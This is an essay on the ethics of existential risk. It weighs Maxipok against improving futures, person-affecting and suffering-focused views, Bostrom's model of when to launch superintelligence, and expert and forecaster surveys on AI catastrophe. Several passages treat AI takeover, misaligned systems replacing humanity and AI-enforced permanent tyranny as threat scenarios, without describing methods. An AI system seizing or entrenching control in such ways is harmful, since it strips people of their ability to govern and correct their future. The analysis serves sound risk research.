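The evidence is mixed on whether the best human experiences are far better than ordinary ones. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described his epileptic seizures in similar terms. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's perception of light, sound and weight rises roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there is some evidence that pleasure does too, which would make extreme experiences less extreme than their causes. Both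 could be true if pleasure levels off within each kind of experience but some kinds are far better than others.

MacAskill and Assadi also suggest a thought experiment in which you choose between ten years that are always as good as your best moments so far, and three days of the best experience possible followed by the rest of the ten years at a level no better than being unconscious. Three days is a little under a thousandth of ten years, so you should choose the three days if you believe the best possible experience is well over a thousand times better than your own best. MacAskill and Assadi think the ten good years are better, or at least not clearly worse. But they add that people may lack imagination, and that evolution didn't design humans to be as happy as possible.

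They conclude that nobody should be confident either way. That seems fair, because the survey in particular gives only weak support for a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings.

The low cluster would also contain some very pleasant worlds. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value might sound barren but could still be far better than today's world. Settling permanently for such a future would count as an existential catastrophe, because people would lose nearly all the value they could have had. Preventing existential catastrophe would then include persuading people who are already happy to aim higher, which is part of the work MacAskill and Assadi call for. This defence would save Maxipok, but the principle would then recommend much of what its critics recommend.

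### Shared resources and uncertain theories

Even if valorium exists, different groups might settle different parts of space, and only some might produce it. Suppose the groups that produce valorium hold 30 per cent of the reachable stars and the others produce almost nothing of value. The future then reaches about 30 per cent of its best possible value. If people today could raise that share to 33 per cent, the future would be a tenth better, as large a gain as raising the chance of survival from 80 to 88 per cent. MacAskill and Assadi think this undermines all three defences, because individuals could also divide their own resources between good and bad uses.

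The number of groups may matter. If 10,000 groups held equal shares and each had an independent 30 per cent chance of making valorium, the total would almost always be between 29 and 31 per cent of the best. The likely futures would then fall into two clusters after all, one at zero and one near 30 per cent. People could still move the upper cluster by changing which moral views were common before the settlers left, but they would have to influence many groups. Cotton-Barratt gives a different reason for doubt in *Beyond Maxipok*. He expects trade to make intermediate outcomes less likely, presumably because groups that want different things can often trade so that each gets most of what it wants.

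MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that nobody knows which of these theories is true. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that surviving futures are all about equally good and a 50% chance that they vary widely in value. She should then expect some chance of a middling future, so she has reason to try to improve it.

They admit that this is too quick. If much more is at stake when Dichotomy is true, she should perhaps act as though it were true, just as people insure against unlikely but expensive disasters. To find out, she would need to compare amounts of value between moral theories, and philosophers disagree about how to do this or whether it makes sense. One method treats the best possible outcome as equally good on every theory, which gives Dichotomy no extra weight. Another treats a small difference, such as whether someone stubs a toe, as equally important on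 every theory, which gives a lot of extra weight to a theory on which valorium is a thousand times better than other uses of resources.

But a theory on which valorium is 100,000 times better counts for even more, and one on which it is 10 billion times better counts for more still. Unless her confidence in these theories falls as fast as the factors rise, the most extreme theory she can think of will determine her choice. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a reason to distrust the method, and they point out that groups might divide the stars between them whichever theory is right.

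### Maxipok as a heuristic

Bostrom called Maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, and he accepted in 2013 that existential risk would be a less useful concept if many equally likely futures varied continuously in how good they were. Maxipok has also always covered more than extinction.

In forum comments collected in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt objects that it makes no sense to call a heuristic false, and that the right test is how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics people might use. He thinks MacAskill and Assadi chose an unusually strong version of Maxipok, which forced them to attack an equally strong version of Dichotomy. He finds a weaker version of Dichotomy more plausible: most things that could be locked in and would take humanity away from the best futures would leave it with less than 10 per cent of the value it could otherwise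 have had.

If he is right, people who follow Maxipok would overlook very little. Suppose half of all possible lock-ins would destroy 90 per cent of the future's value and half would destroy 5 per cent. The severe ones would account for about 95 per cent of the expected loss. Working to prevent a 5 per cent loss would be as valuable as working to prevent a 90 per cent loss only if the same effort reduced its probability by 18 times as much. Strong World Government would still be a counterexample, but a good rule of thumb can have occasional counterexamples. Cotton-Barratt also complains that MacAskill and Assadi suggest alternatives without showing that people who pursued them would do better.

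In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that improving the future beyond survival is comparable in priority to ensuring survival, because there is more to gain and fewer people are working on it, although progress is probably harder. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he considers this difficulty "the strongest argument against the better futures perspective".

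Maxipok also has a practical advantage. Rival governments with very different values might all agree not to risk destroying the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values a permanent institution should have. An attempt to choose those values for everyone could easily look like a bid for power.

### Predicting small changes

Progress is hard partly because people can't see far ahead. In *Beyond Maxipok*, Cotton-Barratt describes a "foresight horizon", perhaps a thousand years away or much less, beyond which people mostly can't predict the effects of their actions. Extinction is an exception because it is so stable. If all other effects fade or become unpredictable, the best way to help the distant future is to ensure that humanity reaches the horizon in reasonable shape, and he takes this to be the basis of Maxipok.

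This problem particularly affects small changes to the future, because people may not know whether they are improvements. Suppose a reform will permanently change the future's value by 5 per cent, with a 55 per cent chance of making it better and a 45 per cent chance of making it worse. Its expected benefit is only 0.5 per cent. Uncertainty about whether the effect will last also matters. If the damage from the strong world government might either fade almost at once or last for ever, refusing the government is better only if the damage has more than a 20 per cent chance of lasting.

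MacAskill and Assadi argue that AGI and space settlement could make some effects last indefinitely, and they think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. They add that even someone who doubts this shouldn't adopt Maxipok, because if only the end of civilisation has lasting effects, people should maximise the chance that a civilisation of human origin survives. That goal would give them no reason to work on AI alignment, since machines that had killed or replaced everyone might carry on a civilisation that humans had started. Their argument seems slightly too strong, because a sceptic about other kinds of lock-in could still think that an AI takeover would be permanent.

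Existential risk is hard to predict as well. A reader commenting on Forethought's *Against Maxipok* says the main problem with Maxipok is that nobody knows how to follow it. Slowing AI development might reduce the danger, but so might pressing ahead in the hope that careful developers solve alignment before careless ones build a misaligned system. If people can't tell which is right, the expected benefit of either shrinks, just as it does for the uncertain reform.

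Cotton-Barratt and MacAskill both respond to the uncertainty by aiming for a society that can work out where to go. MacAskill calls this "viatopia", a temporary state from which society could guide itself towards a near-best future. Cotton-Barratt's "good reflective governance" is a way of making decisions that is sound enough to correct and improve itself, and he thinks a world that achieved it would tend to keep it. He would not try to build it yet, because nobody understands well enough what it requires. A thoughtful dictatorship could be just as stable and still miss most of what is valuable. For now he would encourage honesty, cooperation and truth-seeking, which he expects to help whatever the final design.

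## Why might present people, or suffering, come first?

If AGI is delayed, some people now alive would die of diseases that it might have cured. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* sets out the usual answer, which is that this loss is negligible next to a catastrophe that could wipe out all future generations. Many people find that answer hard to accept, but they object to different parts of it.

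### People who are never born

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. If humanity dies out, the people who might have lived in the year 3000 will never exist, so on this view the loss of their lives doesn't make extinction worse. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed this up by saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

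Someone who holds this view will give the common answer to Parfit's question about the two nuclear wars. To them, killing the last 80 million people is dreadful because of what it does to those people, and the billion years of history that might have followed add nothing to the loss. Extinction still matters a great deal on this view, but it no longer outweighs everything else. Cutting the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, which is as good as preventing four outbreaks that would each kill 20 million.

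A person-affecting view that counts extinction as less bad seems to make little difference to how bad losses are when people survive them. A permanent tyranny, for example, would always have subjects who suffered from it. Anyone who holds such a view might reasonably fear an irreversible takeover more than a war that killed everyone.

Parfit identified a difficulty here, the non-identity problem. Who is born depends on who has children together, and when. A world takeover would change millions of people's careers, marriages and daily routines, so within a few generations almost no one alive would have existed without it. A woman born in the regime's third century can't complain that it made her worse off, provided her life is worth living, because otherwise she would never have lived. On a strict person-affecting view, the charter that nobody can amend harms the people alive when it comes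 into force and hardly anyone born later.

Many holders of the view soften this by accepting an asymmetry, on which there is a reason not to create a miserable life but no reason to create a happy one. They can then object to a regime that makes lives not worth living, though not to a comfortable one. A wider version of the view says that if people are going to exist either way, it is worse for badly off people to exist than for different, well-off people to exist in their place. On this version, the charter is objectionable for as long as it lasts. But this version gives up the idea that made the view attractive, that a harm needs a victim who could have been better off.

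### Suffering that happiness can't repay

Suffering-focused views prioritize preventing extreme suffering over creating happiness. People who hold these views think that someone being tortured needs help urgently, whereas missing out on joy is not an emergency for anyone. They also think that no number of contented people elsewhere can compensate the person being tortured.

How far this argument goes depends on how much happiness it takes to outweigh suffering. Suppose humanity has a 99 per cent chance of a happy future and a 1 per cent chance of one in which the same number of people are tortured. Someone who thinks one tortured life outweighs ten happy ones will still want humanity to survive. If she thinks it outweighs a hundred, she won't. If she thinks no amount of happiness could compensate for torture, she won't want humanity to survive even if the chance of torture is far smaller.

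The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that a ruler who cared only about suffering ought to kill everyone painlessly if he could. Almost nobody accepts that conclusion. People also put up with pain for later happiness in their own lives. Suffering-focused thinkers reply that choosing this for oneself is different from imposing it on a stranger. Many of them give suffering priority but also value other things, such as people's wish to go on living.

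Permanence matters on this view too, because suffering can be permanent. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a torture state lasting a million years means as many expected years of suffering as the certainty of one lasting 1,000 years. Someone who holds this view may therefore fear lock-in much more than extinction, though they may even welcome a lock-in that keeps suffering from spreading beyond the Earth.

The table compares these verdicts with the total view, which adds up everybody's wellbeing whoever they are.

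| View | Painless extinction | Permanent tyranny with mostly miserable lives | Comfortable charter nobody can amend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Vast loss if the future would have been good | Vast loss, perhaps worse than extinction | Large loss if better futures were likely |
| Strict person-affecting, with the asymmetry | Harms people now alive | Harms people now alive and every miserable person later | Harms people now alive, then hardly anyone |
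| Wide person-affecting | Harms people now alive | Harms every generation | Harms every generation that could have been better off |
| Strictly suffering-focused | Little loss, perhaps a gain | Worst of the three | Possibly welcome |

### Whose losses, and whose idea of potential?

Other critics object to adding up wellbeing at all. Alice Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, argues that longtermists try to measure wellbeing from an abstract standpoint outside any particular society, and that injustice can't be seen from there. She thinks that understanding why a group keeps suffering requires knowing its history and the institutions that reproduce the harm. Her main example is climate change, which is already killing and uprooting people. Most of the harm falls on racialised and Indigenous groups whom earlier injustices left exposed. Longtermists rank climate change below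 rogue AI and engineered pathogens because it probably won't kill everyone.

The philosopher Peter Singer has suggested a compromise, which is to help people escape poverty and get an education. He thinks this is as likely as almost anything to move history in the right direction, and would be good even if this turns out not to be a decisive moment. Crary rejects this too, because it still treats the problem as one of raising wellbeing and leaves the unjust institutions unchanged.

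Her complaint also applies to the word "bounded", since the people killed in a genocide don't come back when it ends. Someone harmed today also has a personal claim to redress, which adding up total harms and benefits leaves out. If police wrongly arrest a man because a face-recognition system misidentified him, he is owed an apology and compensation, even if the money would do more good funding alignment research.

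A longtermist can reply that justice is owed to later people too. Crary herself says that social movements have long fought for a just and livable future. A tyranny that AI made permanent would be an extreme case of the structural injustice she describes, and no movement could end it. So her argument is a stronger objection to ranking harms by whether anyone survives them than to treating irreversible harms as especially bad. It is also little help in choosing between two just claims that compete for the same money.

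Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, ask whose idea of "potential" the field is using. They argue that Bostrom's definition of existential risk rests on transhumanism (roughly, the view that exploring ways of living beyond the human would be valuable), total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism, and that very few people hold all three views. They cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of views that includes utilitarianism. Their best example is a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for another billion years without major new technology. Many people would call this future a triumph, but Bostrom's classification makes it permanent stagnation, and so an existential catastrophe, in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone.

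Cremer and Kemp recommend studying extinction and global catastrophe separately from the question of which futures are good, and letting a much wider public help make the remaining judgements. This separation works well enough for extinction, but not for a permanent limitation, because we can't decide whether, for example, a charter that can never be amended is a loss without deciding which futures are good.

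Bostrom's defenders could answer that keeping choices open lets later people, who will have different values, decide for themselves. That is fairer than fixing one ideal today, but it isn't neutral, because someone who thinks humanity should stay on Earth permanently will see the option of settling the galaxy as a danger.

### Tiny probabilities and unknown effects

Some people are willing to count future generations but distrust the calculations that result. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström recalls his unease about Bostrom's calculation that even a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth a vast number of lives. He wrote in 2016 that he dreaded politicians taking it literally as a guide to policy.

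*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, 2021) shows that it is surprisingly hard to say what is wrong with such reasoning. Imagine you are about to die and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years, which has a 99.9 per cent chance of working. He then offers a hundred years, with the chance reduced by a thousandth of its value, and so on. Each swap looks worth making. But after 50,000 swaps, the ticket promises 1 followed by 50,000 zeros years of life and has a less than one in 10²¹ chance of working, so you will almost certainly die today.

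Beckstead and Thomas call someone reckless if she accepts every swap, and timid if she refuses at some point, since she then won't give up even a tiny amount of probability for a gain of any size. The only alternative is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, and then it is hard to see how anyone could rank her options at all.

The paradox is a good reason to distrust conclusions that need astronomical numbers to work, but concern about AI doesn't have to depend on such numbers. If the chance of a catastrophe is a few per cent, a government that regulates AI isn't acting on a tiny probability. A single donor may be, if Tarsney's pessimistic guess about what $1 million can achieve is right. But one vote hardly ever decides a national election, and few people think voting is fanatical. Much depends on how good the evidence is for those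 few per cent. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about the leading arguments for AI catastrophe may make work on poverty, global health or climate change relatively more attractive.

The possible size of a long-term effect is also no guide to action if nobody can tell whether the effect will be good or bad. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* describes someone urging a country to enter a catastrophic war because, by his calculations, it will bring enormous benefits over the next billion years. Almost everyone would refuse, mainly because they don't believe anyone can make such predictions.

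Greaves separates two kinds of ignorance in *Cluelessness* (2016). In the first, people have no more reason to expect harm than good, as with the distant effects of helping a stranger across the road, so she thinks they can ignore those effects. In the second, which she calls "complex cluelessness", there are real arguments on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, alignment research might prevent an AI takeover, or it might make AI more useful and so speed up its arrival.

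Complex cluelessness favours present people less than one might expect. Saving a child's life today also affects population, politics and the climate for centuries, and nobody knows whether the overall effect is good. Someone who wants to count all the consequences is therefore as unsure about funding a clinic as about supporting an AI treaty. She could stop counting the distant consequences, as strict person-affecting views mostly do, or she could concentrate on extinction and lock-in, whose distant effects are easier to foresee. If she chose the second option, she would still have to work out what makes extinction and lock-in less likely.

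### What delay would cost the living

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) asks when superintelligence should arrive on a person-affecting view, in which only existing people count. This choice is notable because his earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* emphasizes the value of future lives. He doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is correct, and he leaves an analysis that includes future people for later work.

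He starts from the fact that everyone alive today will die anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine reduces everyone's chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it raises life expectancy if the chance of disaster, x, is below about 97 per cent, because then (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40. The result depends on ageing being curable. If success would give people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

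People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the chance that launching today would kill everyone, and r the rate at which research reduces that chance. Expected years of life with a launch at time t are

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The left-hand term counts the years that people live before the launch. The other multiplies the chance of living to see it by the chance that it goes well and by 1,400 years. The best time to launch is

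t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if this is negative. The table gives some of the results.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
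| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The 31-year figure corrects a misprint that a reader found by rebuilding the model.) Long delays are worthwhile only when the risk is high and falls slowly. If a year's delay cuts a 50 per cent risk by a tenth, the chance of a safe launch rises from 50 to 55 per cent, while about one person in forty dies waiting, so the delay is well worth it. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the same delay raises the chance of a safe launch only from 80 to 82 per cent, which barely makes up for the deaths.

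Bostrom also varies the assumptions. If people discount later years by 3 per cent, centuries of extra life are worth much less, and with a 50 per cent risk that never falls they should never launch. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, they should again launch at once. He also allows for people valuing their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. With all three changes, and a 50 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay is about eight years, after which the launch would still have a one in five chance of killing everyone.

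He thinks safety research will go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system. In one of his scenarios, where AGI is ten years away and the risk would be 50 per cent without further work, the best pause once it arrives is 1.3 years. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but says it isn't a policy recommendation, partly because attempts at a pause could go wrong, for instance by becoming a permanent ban.

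The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally want an earlier launch than healthy, comfortable people. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, Bostrom expects the best launch date to be even earlier.

The assumption of a constant death rate overstates the harm of waiting. At a rate of 1 in 40, 200 million of today's 8 billion people would die in the first year. The actual number is about 62 million a year (170,000 a day), or just under 0.8 per cent, because deaths are concentrated in old age. With that lower rate in the formula, the best delay for a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year is about 11 years instead of 8 months. The true best delay would be somewhat shorter, since the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

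### Objections to the surgery comparison

A patient decides for herself whether to have surgery, and Häggström argues that nobody should risk an AI catastrophe on humanity's behalf without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's people. He complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He also expects that most people would not consent to even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000.

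In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answers a similar comment by saying that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the risks. That is fair, but the calculation averages over everyone, so a person who was content with her 40 years would face the risks of the operation because somebody else wanted 1,400.

Living people also care about more than their own survival. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects in the same discussion that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom replies that love for children favours delay, love for elderly parents favours haste, and the two may roughly cancel out. He accepts that his model leaves out the wish for humanity to continue.

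How long to delay superintelligence depends heavily on how much people care about future generations. Another commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considered the case where people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations. If the risk of extinction at launch starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the delay grows from 8 months to 11 years. People could still expect about 1,000 years of life, and the chance of extinction at launch falls from about 19 to 6 per cent. People would no longer launch at once in any of the cases Bostrom had considered. For someone who cared only about humanity's survival, deaths from old age wouldn't be a reason to launch sooner. If the only other danger was a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of extinction, the same formula would give a delay of about 29 years.

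The model also has only two endings, and neither is a permanent tyranny. One commenter says a typical near-miss of alignment is an AI that obeys a few powerful people, who then rule everyone else forever. Suppose a launch has a 70 per cent chance of going well, a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 10 per cent chance of producing a tyranny that uses the new medicine to keep its subjects alive for 1,400 years. Launching would then be worse than never launching if a year under the tyranny were more than about 6.7 times as bad as a good year is good. Suffering-focused people would readily say that it could be. The non-identity problem doesn't weaken this objection, because the people living under that tyranny a thousand years from now would be people alive today.

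Superintelligence may not be the only way to live longer. Several commenters ask why Bostrom doesn't estimate the chance that ordinary medicine will slow ageing, or that people could have their bodies frozen until a cure exists. He agrees that progress on either would justify a slower approach to AI, but notes that longevity research has been slow and hardly anyone chooses to be frozen. In one of his scenarios with an initial risk of 80 per cent, the best pause lengthens from about 6 years to about 18 if people have already stopped dying of old age.

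Binder reached a less extreme result in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021). He was surprised how easily it could be rational for humanity as a whole to accept a risk of a few per cent, and worried that people who cared only about their own survival would accept a much higher one. If so, making AI safer might not always reduce the danger, because selfish developers could respond by launching sooner.

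### Growth against the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones studies a related choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), but the main benefit in his basic model is wealth instead of longer life. A planner who wants the greatest total wellbeing decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth and carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The planner should keep it running as long as

g > δ × v,

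where g is yearly growth, δ is the yearly risk, and v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption.

Suppose that AI makes people 10 per cent richer each year with a 1 per cent risk of extinction, and that a year of life is worth six years' consumption (v = 6). The risk from another year of AI is then equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain, so the planner continues. But v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need of extra money. If every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of wellbeing, v reaches 10 after 40 years and the planner stops. By then people are about 55 times as rich, and the total risk of extinction is 33 per cent. If the benefits of wealth level off faster (a curvature of 2 in the economist's usual utility function, instead of 1), the planner stops after four and a half years,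 with people 57 per cent richer and a total risk of about 4 per cent.

The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Bostrom notes that Jones's planner will accept a much greater total risk if AI also reduces mortality. The reason is that extra life, unlike extra consumption, doesn't lose its value just because people are already rich. Most of the willingness to accept risk in Bostrom's own results comes from the 1,400 years of life.

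Jones's planner cares about the future, but the length of the future doesn't affect the simple rule. In a longer future, more people would be lost to extinction and more would enjoy the extra wealth, so the loss and the gain grow together. This holds only if people could not have become rich without AI. If slower growth would have brought them to the same level a century later, AI only brings the benefit forward, while extinction is still permanent. In a long future, that would favour much more caution. The simple rule also ignores permanent losses that people survive.

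### Why the living need a future

Samuel Scheffler gives a reason to care about later generations that doesn't depend on adding up their happiness. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks you to imagine that you will live out your natural life, but the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after your death. He thinks most people would find this devastating, and that many of their activities would seem to lose their point. A cancer researcher, for example, might wonder why she should bother. In his other case, nobody dies early but everyone has become infertile, and he expects a similar despair. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes nearly the same point, saying that practically any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe even if everyone alive had a happy life.

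If Scheffler is right, Bostrom's model is incomplete because it measures how many years people would have, but not how much those years would be worth to them if nobody came afterwards.

Present work also depends on what kind of future follows. A scientist relies on successors who keep asking questions, so a regime that permanently ended free inquiry would cut off her work almost as surely as human extinction would, even with billions of people still alive. The argument is weaker for the very distant future. The sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, but hardly any cancer researchers give up their work because of this.

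Johann Frick, in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, which gives people a reason to keep it going but not to create as many people as possible. Similarly, someone who values tigers wants the species to survive but doesn't need tigers on every planet. On this view, extinction is a grave loss even if it wrongs no unborn person, and the loss isn't a trillion times greater because humanity might have filled the galaxy. Frick writes about survival, but the argument extends naturally to lock-in if humanity is valuable partly for its ability to think, create and govern itself.

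Cremer and Kemp accept that reasons of this sort, such as obligations between generations, explain why people with very different moral views should care about extinction, but they deny that these reasons support the stronger claim that most of what matters lies in the far future. Scheffler's argument doesn't depend on that claim, because it starts from what living people already care about.

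## How do forecasters and the public judge the two?

If living people care about what comes after them, as Scheffler argues, then their own judgments of these dangers matter. Researchers have asked AI experts and practised forecasters how likely an AI catastrophe is, and members of the public how bad one would be. Hardly any of the questions distinguish extinction from a permanent loss that people survive.

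### AI researchers' estimates

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks them how likely future progress in AI is to lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The newest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, though the answers date from December 2024.

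| Survey | Respondents | Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 (1,321 for this question) | The same | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | The same | 10% |

The 2016 figure, from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), isn't strictly comparable, because it is conditional on human-level AI arriving and covers outcomes that may not be permanent.

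The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but opinion probably moved much less. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that in 2023 between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, depending on the wording. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the 2024 share as 51 per cent for three wordings combined. Because people like round numbers, a median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when only a few respondents change their minds.

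Both averages hide wide disagreement. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 survey put the probability at 1 per cent or less and another quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

The wording of the question also affects the answers. In 2023 AI Impacts gave some respondents a narrower question, about human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome. Their median was 10 per cent, against 5 per cent for the broader question. If both groups were consistent and held similar views, the narrower question's median should have been no higher than the broader one's, because the broader question covers every disaster that the narrower one does. Perhaps the mention of lost control made a disaster easier to picture. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic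 Risks* reports the more basic complaint that asking about extinction at all promotes the idea that AI could cause it.

Survey results also depend on who answers. AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals, using 19,874 addresses, and about 10 per cent replied. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Some of them are much more worried. In interviews described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10 per cent or more. But the interviewers found people through their own contacts, and those with something to say were more likely to agree to an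 interview.

Self-selection can greatly change the result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question from people attending a Harvard event on the subject. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5 per cent.

The December 2024 answers may also be out of date. In that survey, 34 per cent of researchers said they would be most optimistic if AI developed more slowly over the next five years, and another 34 per cent chose faster development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The questions differ, so this is only weak evidence that opinion has shifted.

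Estimates from AI models vary far less than those from researchers. Kauk (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The median estimate was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of estimates ran from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, compared with 0 to 70 per cent for the researchers in 2023. The models' estimates are poor evidence about the risk because the models were trained on text that includes the surveys, and 18 per cent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

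### Catastrophe and extinction as separate questions

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests, to forecast the risks of catastrophe and extinction separately. The participants made forecasts, argued in teams and then revised their numbers. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and counted any fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction.

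| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Ratio | 5.6 | 4 |
| Anything causes a catastrophe | 9% | 20% |
| Anything causes extinction | 1% | 6% |
| Ratio | 9 | 3.3 |

The experts in the rows on AI are specialists in AI. Both they and the superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe would probably leave survivors. The experts' medians imply that about one in four AI catastrophes would end in extinction, and the superforecasters' medians imply between one in five and one in six. These ratios are rough, because dividing one group median by another doesn't give the ratio that a typical member had in mind.

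The experts' two figures differ by 9 percentage points, which is the chance of an AI catastrophe that leaves survivors. Most such catastrophes would be bounded harms if survivors usually recovered. At the lower end of Rodriguez's estimate, a 97 per cent chance of recovery, they would add only about a 0.3 per cent chance of permanent collapse to the 3 per cent chance of extinction. But her estimate leaves out AI systems that stop people from rebuilding, which may be among the things the experts feared.

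Superforecasters' and experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by AI differ by a factor of about eight, and debate did little to narrow the gap. In 2025 the Institute checked forecasts whose dates had passed and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI system did so that July. The experts were less wrong, but this doesn't show that they are right about extinction, because people who did better on the short-term questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks.

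The Institute has since set up a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, to forecast AI's progress and effects. Portfolio reports that the public expects slower progress than the panel's experts on 71 per cent of the questions, and that the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies. Faster progress would bring forward both kinds of harm, so these forecasts don't help distinguish between them.

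The Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes a smaller project from spring 2023, in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks in discussion. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was about 20 per cent among the worried and 0.1 per cent among the sceptics. When the Institute asked about the next thousand years and widened the outcome to include severe declines in population or wellbeing, the medians were about 40 and 30 per cent. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about speed. The sceptics expected people to have far more time to prepare, but they weren't confident that the outcome would be good.

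### Why no forecast isolates a permanent loss with survivors

The table shows which of four possible outcomes each question covers.

| Outcome | AI Impacts question | Tournament: catastrophe | Tournament: extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A war with AI weapons kills a fifth of humanity, and the rest recover | No | Yes | No |
| A tyranny uses AI to rule for ever, without mass killing | Yes | No | No |
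| A comfortable charter that nobody can amend | Unclear | No | No |

Only the AI Impacts question covers the tyranny, and it combines that outcome with extinction. Suppose two researchers both answer 10 per cent. One thinks there is a 9 per cent chance that AI kills everyone and a 1 per cent chance that people survive under permanent control, and the other thinks the reverse. Despite giving the same answer, the second researcher might have much more to fear from the distant future on a strict person-affecting view with the asymmetry. Neither answer would include a permanent loss as mild as Harm B, which takes 5 per cent of each century's value, because nobody would call that similar to extinction.

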